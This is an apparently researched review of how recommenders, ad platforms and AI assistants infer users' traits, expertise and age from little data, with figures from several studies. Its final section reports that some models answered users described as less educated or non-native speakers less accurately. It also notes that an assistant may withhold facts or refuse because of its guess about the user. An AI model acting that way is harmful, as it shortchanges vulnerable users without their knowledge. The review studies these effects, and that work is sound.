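A model with little data about a new user may fill the gap with stereotypes. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested models that were given only a user's sensitive attributes. When the models were not given those either, they mostly recommended Western films, much as they did for users described as Western. Leaving out the attributes does not solve the problem, because a language model can infer gender or age from names, pronouns and writing style, as *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*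 (2026) notes.

The Agentic-Priors method of Arcanjo and colleagues keeps the language model's guesses separate from the learning that follows. It asks the model how a person would trade one thing against another, for example how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A standard formula then turns these answers into predictions:

chance of choosing an option = exp(score of that option) / sum of exp(score) over all options

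The score is the sum of the option's attributes, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. If the model estimates that someone would pay 30 francs to save an hour, each extra minute of travel lowers the score as much as an extra half franc in price. A car journey that is 90 minutes faster than the train but costs 30 francs more would therefore score higher if all else were equal. These estimates are the center of a bell curve of possible preferences, and ordinary statistical updating shifts the curve as the person makes choices.

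Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each of seven surveys. The table shows the percentage of choices each kind of prior predicted correctly before the method had any of the person's own choices. "Details" means facts such as age, income or car ownership. The population priors were fitted to other people's answers in the same survey.

| Survey | Uninformed prior | Language model | Language model with details | Population data | Population data with details |
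|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

When given details, the language model beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains, in the two travel surveys, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than picking at random. The smallest gain, for electric cars, left the method only 3.5 points above a coin toss.

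Priors fitted to population data with the same details were 6 to 17 points more accurate than the language model, a statistically significant lead in every survey except the one on beer. In six of the seven surveys, answers from about six people or fewer were enough to match the language model's accuracy, while the beer survey took about 65 people. The language model is therefore most useful to a service that has almost no users yet.

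Personal details often failed to help the language model. One might blame the model for using them badly, but they rarely helped the population priors much either. They added 7 points for London travel and 8 for beer, where they included car ownership and the person's usual type of beer, and less than 2 points elsewhere. Concrete facts were no guarantee: the American car survey recorded daily mileage and access to charging, and the gain there was 0.1 points. (Arcanjo and colleagues did deliberately limit how far details could shift the population priors, which may understate their value.)

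People's own choices helped much more. Three observed trips raised the accuracy of the language model's prior for London travellers from 62 to 81 percent, and five beer choices raised it from 48 to 74 percent in the beer survey. In the London, beer and electric car surveys, the uninformed prior caught up with the language model's prior in accuracy after a single choice.

Arcanjo and colleagues did not compare errors between groups, although all seven surveys recorded age and most recorded gender. Predictions for older travellers or for women could therefore have been much worse than the average of 62 percent. A moderate difference would have been hard to detect anyway with only 100 test users per survey.

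### What carries over to assistants

Like the news platform's engineers, an assistant's developers are tempted to keep whichever version does best on average, and people who send two messages and leave may count for little in that average. As with MeLU, a small gap between groups does not show that an assistant ignores gender. A better check is to change only the user's apparent gender and compare the answers.

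The success of Agentic-Priors carries over less easily to assistants, which usually respond directly to the conversation instead of passing their guesses to a separate statistical learner. Arcanjo and colleagues tested something closer to how assistants work by giving the same language model a person's details and past choices and asking it to predict the next choice directly. This was never significantly better than updating an explicit prior, and in four surveys it fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. The model was fairly small and had its reasoning mode switched off, so leading assistants may learn better from what they read.

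An assistant starts with more information about a new user than a film recommender does, because the user's first message states a request and often gives some context. But a recommender ranks a fixed list, so it can use ten places to cover several possible tastes, and a click soon shows whether one of them was right. An assistant usually writes a single answer at one level of difficulty, and it seldom gets feedback showing that it misjudged the reader.

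This also makes assistants harder to study. Wu and colleagues could calculate how badly each group fared because they had a record of what people clicked. With assistants, there is no record of the answer each user should have received, so researchers have to ask the users or build tests in which they already know the facts about the person.

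## How accurate are inferred profiles when people check them?

Researchers can show people the profile a company holds on them and ask what it got right. They can also open test accounts that follow a script and record how the system responds. People can judge whether a guess about them is true, but many participants have used the service for years. Test accounts can be minutes old, which makes them useful for studying profiles built from little data, but there is no real person to check the system's guesses against.

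### What people thought of their advertising profiles

Facebook sorts its users into categories for advertisers and lets each user see their own. Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, surveyed a representative sample of 963 American users for the Pew Research Center. Each person logged in, opened the page that listed their categories and answered questions about it. Of all users, including the 11 percent whose page was empty, 59 percent said the list reflected their interests very or somewhat accurately, though only 13 percent chose "very accurately". Another 27 percent said the list was not very or not at all accurate. Among people who had a list, about two thirds thought it accurate and three in ten did not.

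Facebook had also given about half of the users a political label, and 27 percent of those users said the label did not describe them well. The figure was 20 percent for people who called themselves liberal, 25 percent for conservatives and 36 percent for moderates. Shrinkage should have made the labels most accurate for moderates, but they were least accurate for that group. Perhaps a few clicks on partisan pages were enough for Facebook to label a moderate as liberal or conservative. But only about 490 people in the survey had a label, so the estimated differences between groups are imprecise.

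Facebook assigned a fifth of users a "multicultural affinity", a category for people whose activity on the site matched an interest in African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture. Of these users, 37 percent said they had no strong affinity with their assigned group, and 39 percent said they did not belong to it. Facebook had no such category for white culture, so it could not wrongly assign users an affinity with it.

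In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) asked people about single interests instead of whole lists. They recruited 138 people in the United States and 82 in Pakistan, who installed a browser extension that collected their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers (companies that collect and sell information about people), BlueKai and eXelate. Each person then rated the relevance of 20 interests, picked at random from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles, on a five-point scale. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 percent of them.

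The other 73 percent are not necessarily wrong, since the scale allowed for a mild interest. But some of the entries are hard to defend. For example, one of the ten most common Facebook interests among these Americans and Pakistanis was Entre Ríos, a province of Argentina.

The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Someone who cares strongly about a quarter of the items on a list, and a little about another quarter, might well call the list somewhat accurate. The most common Facebook interests also included food, music and technology, which a system could assign to anyone without using data on their clicks. To measure how much a platform has learned about a person, researchers would need to have her rate both her own list and a stranger's, then compare the ratings.

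Profiles of the same person also differed between companies. After Bashir and colleagues translated all the interests into common categories, the Google, BlueKai and eXelate profiles typically overlapped by no more than 25 percent. Each company might still have been right about a different part of the person's life. Participants checking a list can easily strike out false interests, but they may not think of every missing one.

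A company may also leave some guesses out of the profile it shows users, so users can't correct them. Bashir and colleagues cite two earlier audits in which Google appeared to infer sensitive attributes and let advertisers use them, although those attributes were not in the profile users saw.

### Were these short histories?

The Facebook survey reported accuracy for all users together, so it doesn't show how accurate the profiles of newer users were. Newer users did have shorter lists of inferred categories. Of those who had used Facebook for at least ten years, 48 percent had 21 or more categories, compared with 22 percent of those who had used it for less than five. Someone who joined last week may therefore find an empty page, while a long-standing user finds one with mistakes on it.

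Companies buy data from each other, so a website can have a long profile of a first-time visitor and may treat that person according to another company's old guesses. Bashir and colleagues found an average of 422 interests per person in BlueKai's profiles, much of it from partners such as other brokers and shops' loyalty schemes. They collected each participant's last 100 days of browsing, and for the typical participant it could explain less than 9 percent of the interests in the Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate profile. For Google, browsing and search history together explained 45 percent. The unexplained interests may have come from older browsing, other devices or purchased data.

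### Test accounts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how quickly a video app infers that someone likes fishing. She opens two accounts on the same day, on identical phones in the same town. A script on one phone plays every fishing video to the end and skips everything else, while a script on the other watches and skips at random. After every ten videos, she compares how much fishing each feed contains. Without the second phone, she could not tell whether the app had reacted to the script or fishing videos were just popular that afternoon.

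This design measures how fast a system with no prior data reacts to a known history, but it provides little evidence of accuracy. If the feed fills with fishing after thirty videos, the inferred profile is right for a keen angler but wrong for someone who watched the same videos only to pass the time while waiting for a bus. Scripts also behave more consistently than people, who get distracted and leave videos playing, so an app will probably react more slowly to a real new user than to a test account.

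Test accounts are more useful for checking accuracy when the script determines the right response, because nobody has to ask a real user what it should have been. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media for families. On a new account linked to a parent's, a tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote about harming herself for 15 minutes, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Tests of 30 minutes and an hour also produced none. These histories were short, but the tests checked whether ChatGPT would act on what the tester had told it, not whether it could guess her age.

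### What a language model concludes from real conversations

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) made the most direct human check of the kind of profile that assistants with memory build from what people type. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and grouped the conversations by internet address to approximate individual users. They then had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, list everything that each user's conversations stated or implied about that user, with a reason and a confidence score for each item. They removed items with confidence below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates.

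Three paid annotators read the conversations and marked each inferred attribute as making sense, possibly making sense or not making sense. The people who had written the conversations never saw the results. The annotators judged 1,983 attributes of 77 users, 30 of whom came from artificial conversations written for earlier tests. At least one annotator doubted or rejected 1,225 of the attributes. In a smaller sample of 250, the average acceptance rate was 58 percent.

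The share of inferred attributes that were doubtful or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for artificial ones. Tests on artificial users, which are much cheaper to run, therefore make these systems look more accurate than they are.

Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, sort the doubtful attributes by what had gone wrong. In 54 percent of cases, the extracting model had overgeneralized, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In 20 percent, the conversation lacked the necessary evidence. In another 16 percent, the model had treated details of the task as facts about the user, for example by attributing five years of marketing experience to someone who had asked for help with a fictional cover letter. Even the profiles that Zhang and colleagues print as typical contain some odd entries, such as a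 note that a user who likes Tina Turner's music may not have heard the latest news about her.

A model overgeneralizes when it infers a lasting trait from one translation request. It gives a single message far too much weight, though it may also be relying on a stereotype about who asks for translations. The opposite happened to Dana, the nurse whose first message counted for little.

The annotators judged whether the evidence supported each profile entry, not whether the entry was true, so the figure of 58 percent does not mean that 42 percent of the profile was false. A user who asked for one translation may really have been learning French, even though the annotators would have been right to doubt it. Users might have recognized themselves in some of the rejected entries and objected to some of the accepted ones. The annotators also often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score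 of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each user in the study had at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, so the histories were not very short. With only two messages, a model has even less evidence for inferring a stable trait, but it might also infer fewer of them, and we can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

Accurate attributes did not help much either. The annotators judged about 20 percent of the attributes they saw to be relevant to a new request, while the five language models selected 40 to 60 percent. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, one small model selected the attribute "a creative individual" as relevant. When Zhang and colleagues had the models write personalized answers using only the attributes that the annotators had judged relevant, the annotators rated 54.6 percent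 of these answers as no better than a generic one. Language models acting as judges rated the personalized answers higher than people did, so a company that checks its profiles with another model may overestimate how much they help.

### ChatGPT's guess about age

Age is easier to audit than most traits because a passport can verify it, while nothing comparable exists for expertise. It is also the trait that ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, now acts on most openly. OpenAI started rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. Coverage in October, such as *كيف يعرف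 "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, listed the same kinds of signals.

ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 version when its age-detection system is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information. A new account has no usage pattern, so this rule should affect new users most. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests the system may also mistake adults for minors if they are active late at night or ask about subjects that interest teenagers.

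The consequences of a wrong guess grew during the year. At first, the under-18 version mainly restricted content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. Since August, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 has been placed in a separate product, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users need not change anything to be moved there. The product can respond to a request for a quick answer with guiding questions, and it can steer a user who seems to be avoiding homework towards a study mode. This may be good for a 15-year-old, but an adult on an evening course might find it exasperating.

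ChatGPT can wrongly treat adults as minors even if they have given a date of birth, because its age prediction can override the stated age. The prediction can also change later and restrict an account that OpenAI had treated as an adult's. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and information such as the date of birth. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly treated as minors would always have a fast and simple way to verify their age. It now says that the option varies by account, though adults restricted after an updated prediction can verify at any time.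 Some users may also have a legal right to correct a wrong age.

TechRadar reported that some paying adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version, and that some objected less to the restrictions than to having to submit a photograph to remove them. One threatened to delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post online, so they cannot show how common the mistake is.

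OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier plan, *Building towards age prediction*, that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, but neither its announcements nor its help page gives an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The figure doesn't cover adults misclassified as minors, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an adult is to be given the teen version.

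### Why a 90 percent accurate system can be wrong half the time

Suppose 10 percent of users are minors, and the system correctly classifies 90 percent of minors and 90 percent of adults. Among 1,000 users, there are 100 minors and 900 adults. The system correctly flags 90 of the minors and wrongly flags 90 of the adults. Half of the 180 accounts it sends to the teen version therefore belong to adults.

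The result depends on how common minors are and on which mistakes the system makes. The figures in this table are invented, like those in the example:

| Minors among users | Right about minors | Right about adults | Minors flagged per 1,000 users | Adults flagged per 1,000 users | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
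| 10% | 98% | 80% | 98 | 180 | 65% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% | 70 | 270 | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 9 | 9% |

The third row shows what happens if OpenAI accepts more false alarms to miss fewer teenagers. The fourth might describe day-old accounts, for which the system is little more accurate than chance. The last shows that the problem can be solved, but only by a system that is almost never wrong about adults.

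A share of 10 percent may be too high for the accounts where the prediction matters. Teenagers who give their real age are put in the teen version anyway, so the prediction only affects those who don't. If 50 of the 100 minors in the example gave their real age, the system would flag 45 of the other 50 and the same 90 adults, so two thirds of the accounts it moved would belong to adults.

Good calibration would not prevent adults from being sent to the teen version. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 new accounts a 30 percent chance of belonging to a minor, and exactly 300 of them do. If OpenAI sends all 1,000 to the teen version, it moves 700 adults there even though the system's estimates were correct. The mistake, if it is one, is in how OpenAI weighs an adult's irritation against a teenager's safety.

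OpenAI could estimate part of its error rate by counting how many of the users it flags as minors later prove they are adults. That count would be too low, because it would leave out adults who accepted the teen version or stopped using ChatGPT rather than send a stranger a picture of their face.

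## Can an assistant tell how expert someone is from a few messages?

An assistant usually has to judge a user's expertise from the conversation. The judgment matters because answers pitched below a user's level worsen the user's experience, as Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found in *Speaking the Right Language*.

### Why wording misleads

Experts often ask short, plain questions, and novices can copy technical terms. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes an experiment in which both happened. One student, a self-described expert, asked a chatbot for everything it knew about two methods of sharing out a computer's processor time. A language model that saw only this text rated the writer a novice, on the grounds that beginners ask for "everything". Another student asked about the elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity. The question sounds like an accountant's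 because the phrase came from the task instructions, but the student's self-ratings on earlier accounting questions were those of a novice.

Expertise also varies by subject. Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that a doctoral student in computer science may ask about quantum computing without understanding the physics. Past conversations don't solve this problem. In one of their examples, a method that relied on users' earlier questions overrated someone whose chemistry questions had contained terms such as "EPR spectroscopy" and underrated someone else whose computer science questions had looked like quiz items. Some of Park and colleagues' participants changed their minds about their own expertise during a session, as they learned more or ran into something unfamiliar.

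### One question, judged five times

Cao and Huang tested whether a language model at least gives consistent answers about expertise. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in 14 academic subjects, and 50 from ARC-MCAS, a set of school science questions from Massachusetts. For each question, they asked GPT-4o five times to place the writer at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa:

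kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two runs would agree 30 percent of the time by chance and actually agree 59 percent of the time, kappa is 0.29 / 0.70, or 0.41. GPT-4o scored about that on MMLU-Pro when Cao and Huang simply asked it for the level. Some other ways of asking scored much higher:

| Way of asking | Kappa, MMLU-Pro | "Unknown", MMLU-Pro | Kappa, school science | "Unknown", school science |
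|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 28% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.28 | 26% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Majority vote of several answers | 0.85 | 32% | 0.75 | 87% |
| ExpertPrompting, an earlier method | 0.36 | 26% | 0.72 | 94% |

The model could get these high scores without learning anything about the writer. With 50 questions and five runs, an "unknown" rate of 94 percent means that GPT-4o named a level in only 15 of 250 judgments. A kappa of 0.72 shows mainly that it picked out the same few questions each time. Voting can also produce consistency without adding information about the writer. Suppose a model answers "competent" 60 percent of the time and "novice" 40 percent. Two single answers will agree about half the time, but the majority of 101 answers will be "competent" 98 percent of the time.

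Cao and Huang count "unknown" as a failure, though it was arguably the right answer because the questions came from exams rather than users. GPT-4o answered "unknown" far less often for the harder questions, perhaps because a difficult question looks like evidence of an advanced student, even though anyone can paste one in.

### What a question to the user adds

Cao and Huang's own method, PASSING, has the assistant ask about the subject before it answers. The assistant fills in a form with five entries, such as how much the person knows and whether they reason step by step or by intuition. It stops asking when the form is full or it reaches a limit, which happened after 1.2 questions on average.

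In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. PASSING asks what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification, and the user replies that a bigger aperture always seemed to be about zooming in. PASSING then asks how to collect more rainwater, and the user suggests a wider opening. PASSING places the user at the second of the five levels and explains that doubling the aperture roughly quadruples the light.

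The table shows how often each approach identified the right level:

| Model and question set | Direct question to the model | PASSING with simulated users | PASSING with people playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 16% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, school science | 20% | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school science | 22% | 79% | 56% |

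The five levels were equally common, so giving everyone the same level would have been right 20 percent of the time. Without asking the user anything, the models did no better than that. They could hardly have done better, because Cao and Huang assigned each user a level but used ready-made exam questions as the users' messages, so the wording contained no trace of the level. Real users choose their own words, which reveal at least a little about their expertise. The experiment therefore shows that a user's reply can be informative, but it overstates how much PASSING would gain over reading a real message.

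The users were also unusually easy to classify. Most were copies of GPT-4o mini, each given a description of its level and a list of the concepts it knew. A simulated novice knew only the novice-level concepts, and a simulated expert knew them all. The descriptions used the same five headings as PASSING's form. The human participants were ten graduate students in computer science and AI, who played assigned roles using the same descriptions and some sample replies. Real knowledge is patchier. For example, a nurse might know the maximum dose of paracetamol but not how the liver breaks it down.

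Even so, PASSING often underrated experts. On MMLU-Pro, the GPT-4o version recognized all 14 simulated novices but only one of the 14 experts. It underrated seven of the other experts by one level, five by two levels and one by three. In the other three tests, it recognized between 58 and 71 percent of experts. A sensible reply to a simple question may not show whether someone is an expert or merely competent.

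Knowing the level also improved the answers less than one might expect. With GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, accuracy in identifying the level rose from 16 to 77 percent, but simulated users' ratings of how well the answers suited them rose only from 3.69 to 3.83 out of 5. The human role-players' ratings rose more, from 3.41 with an earlier method to 4.62, but they were judging what would suit the person they were pretending to be.

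### Typing rhythm as a clue

Park and colleagues propose ExPerT, a method that estimates users' expertise from how they type, without asking them extra questions. Their 40 participants, mostly university students in their early twenties, used a chatbot to investigate topics in chemistry, computer science and accounting. Before sending each question, they rated their own knowledge of its topic from novice (1) to expert (5), which produced 1,270 rated questions. The ratings are subjective, but participants who considered themselves more expert also did better on a quiz afterwards.

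The software calculated 12 numbers for each word, including typing speed, the number of backspaces and how long the writer paused between keys. Experts tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the question and these numbers, along with ten other questions from the same person and that person's ratings of them. The model's estimates were off by 0.398 levels on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method.

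Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with typing. Of the 1,270 ratings, 651 were novice, 245 beginner, 209 intermediate, 120 proficient and 45 expert. A program that always answered "novice" would therefore have an average error of

(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 = 0.95

This beats all four earlier methods in the comparison. Squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, is less kind to "novice" (2.27, against 1.89 for the best earlier method), but always answering "beginner" beats the earlier methods on both measures:

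| Method | Rated examples from the same person | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Four earlier methods | none | 1.16 to 1.35 | 1.89 to 2.63 |
| Always "beginner" | none | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Always "novice" | none | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| Typing alone | ten | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| Text alone | ten | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Text and typing (ExPerT) | ten | 0.40 | 0.70 |

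The earlier methods were given no information that most questions would come from people who knew little about the topic, and one of them placed most people at the intermediate level. Their prior was wrong, and information about the most common level would have improved their estimates more than the messages did. The best of them also ran on a version of Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4.1. A fairer test comes from three small classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on most of each participant's questions and typing data. Their average errors were 0.87, 0.90 and 1.03, so two of the three beat "always novice".

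ExPerT's main advantage is probably the ten rated examples. With those examples and no typing data, the average error had already fallen to 0.49, and adding typing data reduced it by only another 0.09. Park and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to start from the person's usual level and normally move no more than one level from there. Repeating each person's most common rating in the same subject might have been nearly as accurate, but they did not test this. Like PASSING, ExPerT was worst at recognizing experts, with an F1 score of 43 out of 100 for experts and 86 for novices.

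An assistant has no such examples for someone it has just met. The method performed worse when Park and colleagues used examples from other people instead, and they acknowledge that it may be less reliable for new users. The error of 0.40 therefore applies to people who have already stated their level of expertise ten times, and it would be simpler to ask them again.

Participants rated their satisfaction with ordinary answers at 3.71 out of 5 and with answers adapted to their expertise at 4.36, but the adapted answers used the level they had reported. Park and colleagues tested inferred levels only in a follow-up with 16 of the participants, who rated ordinary answers at 3.59, answers based on the level ExPerT inferred at 3.98, and answers based on their self-reported level at 4.01. The inferred level worked almost as well as the self-reported one, though with only 16 people the study could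 have missed a moderate difference.

### Whom would typing speed penalize?

Someone with a tremor may type slowly and make many corrections on every subject, including her own field. Someone writing in a second language may know exactly what a technical term means and still hesitate over its spelling. Either could lead ExPerT to underestimate the person's knowledge. Under its instructions, strong hesitation over technical terms can lower the estimate by a level, but fluent typing alone cannot raise it.

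The ten examples offer some protection because they show the model how that person normally types. A newcomer lacks this protection. If the system compared her with other people, her slow typing would cause a constant bias of the kind Aigner and Cain described, which a system can correct only if someone has measured it.

Nobody has measured unfairness here. Park and colleagues name motor impairments, unfamiliar devices and typing conditions as possible sources of bias, and add that fatigue can affect typing. They did not test whether the method made larger errors for disabled people, and they recorded participants' native languages without comparing errors by language. Their sample of 40 students, all working on laboratory computers, was probably too small and uniform for such tests.

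### What tutoring software learns from right and wrong answers

Tutoring programs were estimating what people know long before chatbots, and with better evidence, because they set exercises and can mark the answers. Knowledge tracing is the task of estimating from those marks whether a student has mastered a skill, so that the program can stop setting exercises on that skill.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, describe the most common version, Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and it uses four probabilities: that the student knew the skill at the start, that she learns it during any one exercise (t), that she guesses right without knowing it (g), and that she slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it (s). If p is the current probability that she knows the skill, a right answer changes it to

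q = p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × g)

The program then allows for the chance that she learned the skill during the exercise:

new p = q + (1 − q) × t

It usually declares mastery once p exceeds 0.95.

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated two kinds of student who began without the skill. Slow learners had a 5 percent chance of learning it in each exercise, and fast learners had a 30 percent chance. Both had a 20 percent chance of guessing right without the skill and a 20 percent chance of answering wrong with it. A single model fitted to a mixture of the two had a learning rate of about 10 percent. Under that model, four right answers in a row raise p, the estimated probability that the student has the skill, from 0.07 to 0.30, 0.66, 0.89 and 0.97, so the program declares mastery. If the program had used the true values for each kind of student, p after the same four answers would have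 been 0.99 for a fast learner but only 0.84 for a slow one.

The shared model assumes that all students learn at the same rate, so it overrates slow learners and underrates fast ones, much as shrinkage would. More answers change the estimate of whether a student knows the skill, but not the assumed learning rate.

In the simulation, the program with a shared model wrongly declared that 5.5 percent of slow learners had mastered the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of fast learners. With the correct model for each group, the figures were 3.0 and 2.0 percent. Requiring three right answers in a row, a simpler rule that some teaching platforms have used, did worse, at 10.3 and 0.9 percent. Requiring five in a row nearly eliminated the errors but raised the number of unnecessary exercises from about four per student to about ten. All of these were still much fairer than giving everyone the same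 amount of practice, which would have required about 46 unnecessary exercises per student to get the gap as small as the shared model did.

Separate models for slow and fast learners help only if they correctly describe how students learn. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improved gradually instead of suddenly acquiring a skill. The shared model classified slow learners as having mastered the skill when they could answer 49 percent of questions correctly, and fast learners when they could answer 60 percent. With separate models, the figures were 45 and 56 percent, so the gap remained. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) instead proposes adapting the model to each student during the lesson.

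Real students show a similar pattern in some cases. When Corbett and Anderson introduced knowledge tracing in 1994, they noticed that weaker students got too little practice and stronger students too much. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied 8,549 users of the mathematics program MATHia. Its predictions were about equally accurate for weaker and stronger readers on average, but not for some individual skills. An assistant could likewise judge a group's expertise fairly well overall but badly in one subject.

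Newer models based on neural networks still have this problem. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four of them on nearly 16 million answers to mathematics questions. All four predicted answers slightly less well for pupils eligible for free school meals, a British measure of poverty, than for other pupils. The most accurate model had the largest gap, 2.3 points of AUC against 1.8 for the others. Two standard methods for reducing bias made almost no difference.

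These pupils had mostly answered more than a hundred questions each. Short histories make prediction harder, as Zhang, Guo and Li show in *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*. They studied 2,678 pupils who could talk to a chatbot after each mathematics problem, and divided them into tenths by the number of problems attempted. In the group with the worst predictions, two standard models had AUCs of 48 and 54, where 50 is chance. Adding information that a language model extracted from the chats slightly lowered the average AUC across the groups. When the system also learned how much weight to give the chats, the worst group's AUC rose to 57 with both models. That is not far above chance, even though the system had marked answers, which an assistant rarely has.

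## What happens when an assistant acts on a guess about competence?

An assistant that has guessed how much a user knows can adjust its vocabulary to match, which most people would welcome. It can also leave out facts, refuse to answer, or back down when the user disagrees. These changes affect what the user learns, and they are hard to notice because each person sees only one version of the answer.

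### How often do replies aim too high or too low?

Palta and colleagues studied 25,033 conversations between people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. The language model GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, using only the user's messages. Then, using only Copilot's replies, it rated the level of user they seemed to be written for. The replies were pitched above the user's rated level in 57.4 percent of conversations and below it in 4.2 percent.

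The second figure makes underrating look rarer than it was, because nobody can underrate a novice on this scale and GPT-4-Turbo had labelled 64 percent of the users novices. Among the remaining 36 percent, Copilot underrated about one in eight or nine. Some of the overrating may be a labelling error. If GPT-4-Turbo mistook some plainly worded experts for novices, as a model did in the ExPerT study, Copilot's advanced replies suited them. Three of the researchers checked the labels on 150 conversations and agreed with the model at least 70 percent of the time, but they used three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart.

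Another language-model method estimated each user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100. Estimated satisfaction was lower when replies underrated the user's competence, but not when they overrated it. The link with underrating appeared only in complex tasks, such as analyzing or creating something, where the correlation was −0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in satisfaction. In simple tasks it was 0.02.

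These correlations do not show that underrating people's expertise makes them dissatisfied. An expert who asks a hard question may get a poor answer because the question is hard. GPT-4-Turbo might then classify the answer as written for a beginner, and the expert would be unhappy with it whatever Copilot had assumed. Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether overrating does harm, because a novice who gets an answer written for an expert may be impressed and never find out that it skipped something.

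### Are answers less accurate for people who seem less educated?

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024, presented at AAAI in 2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether a model's accuracy depends on who seems to be asking. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote broken English.

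On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for less educated users, and for non-native speakers of English, than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude was less accurate for less educated users. Claude and Llama were also less accurate for non-native speakers, though the evidence was weaker, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

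Dr. Williams and Alexei differ in much besides schooling, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, in which only the level of education changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
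|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
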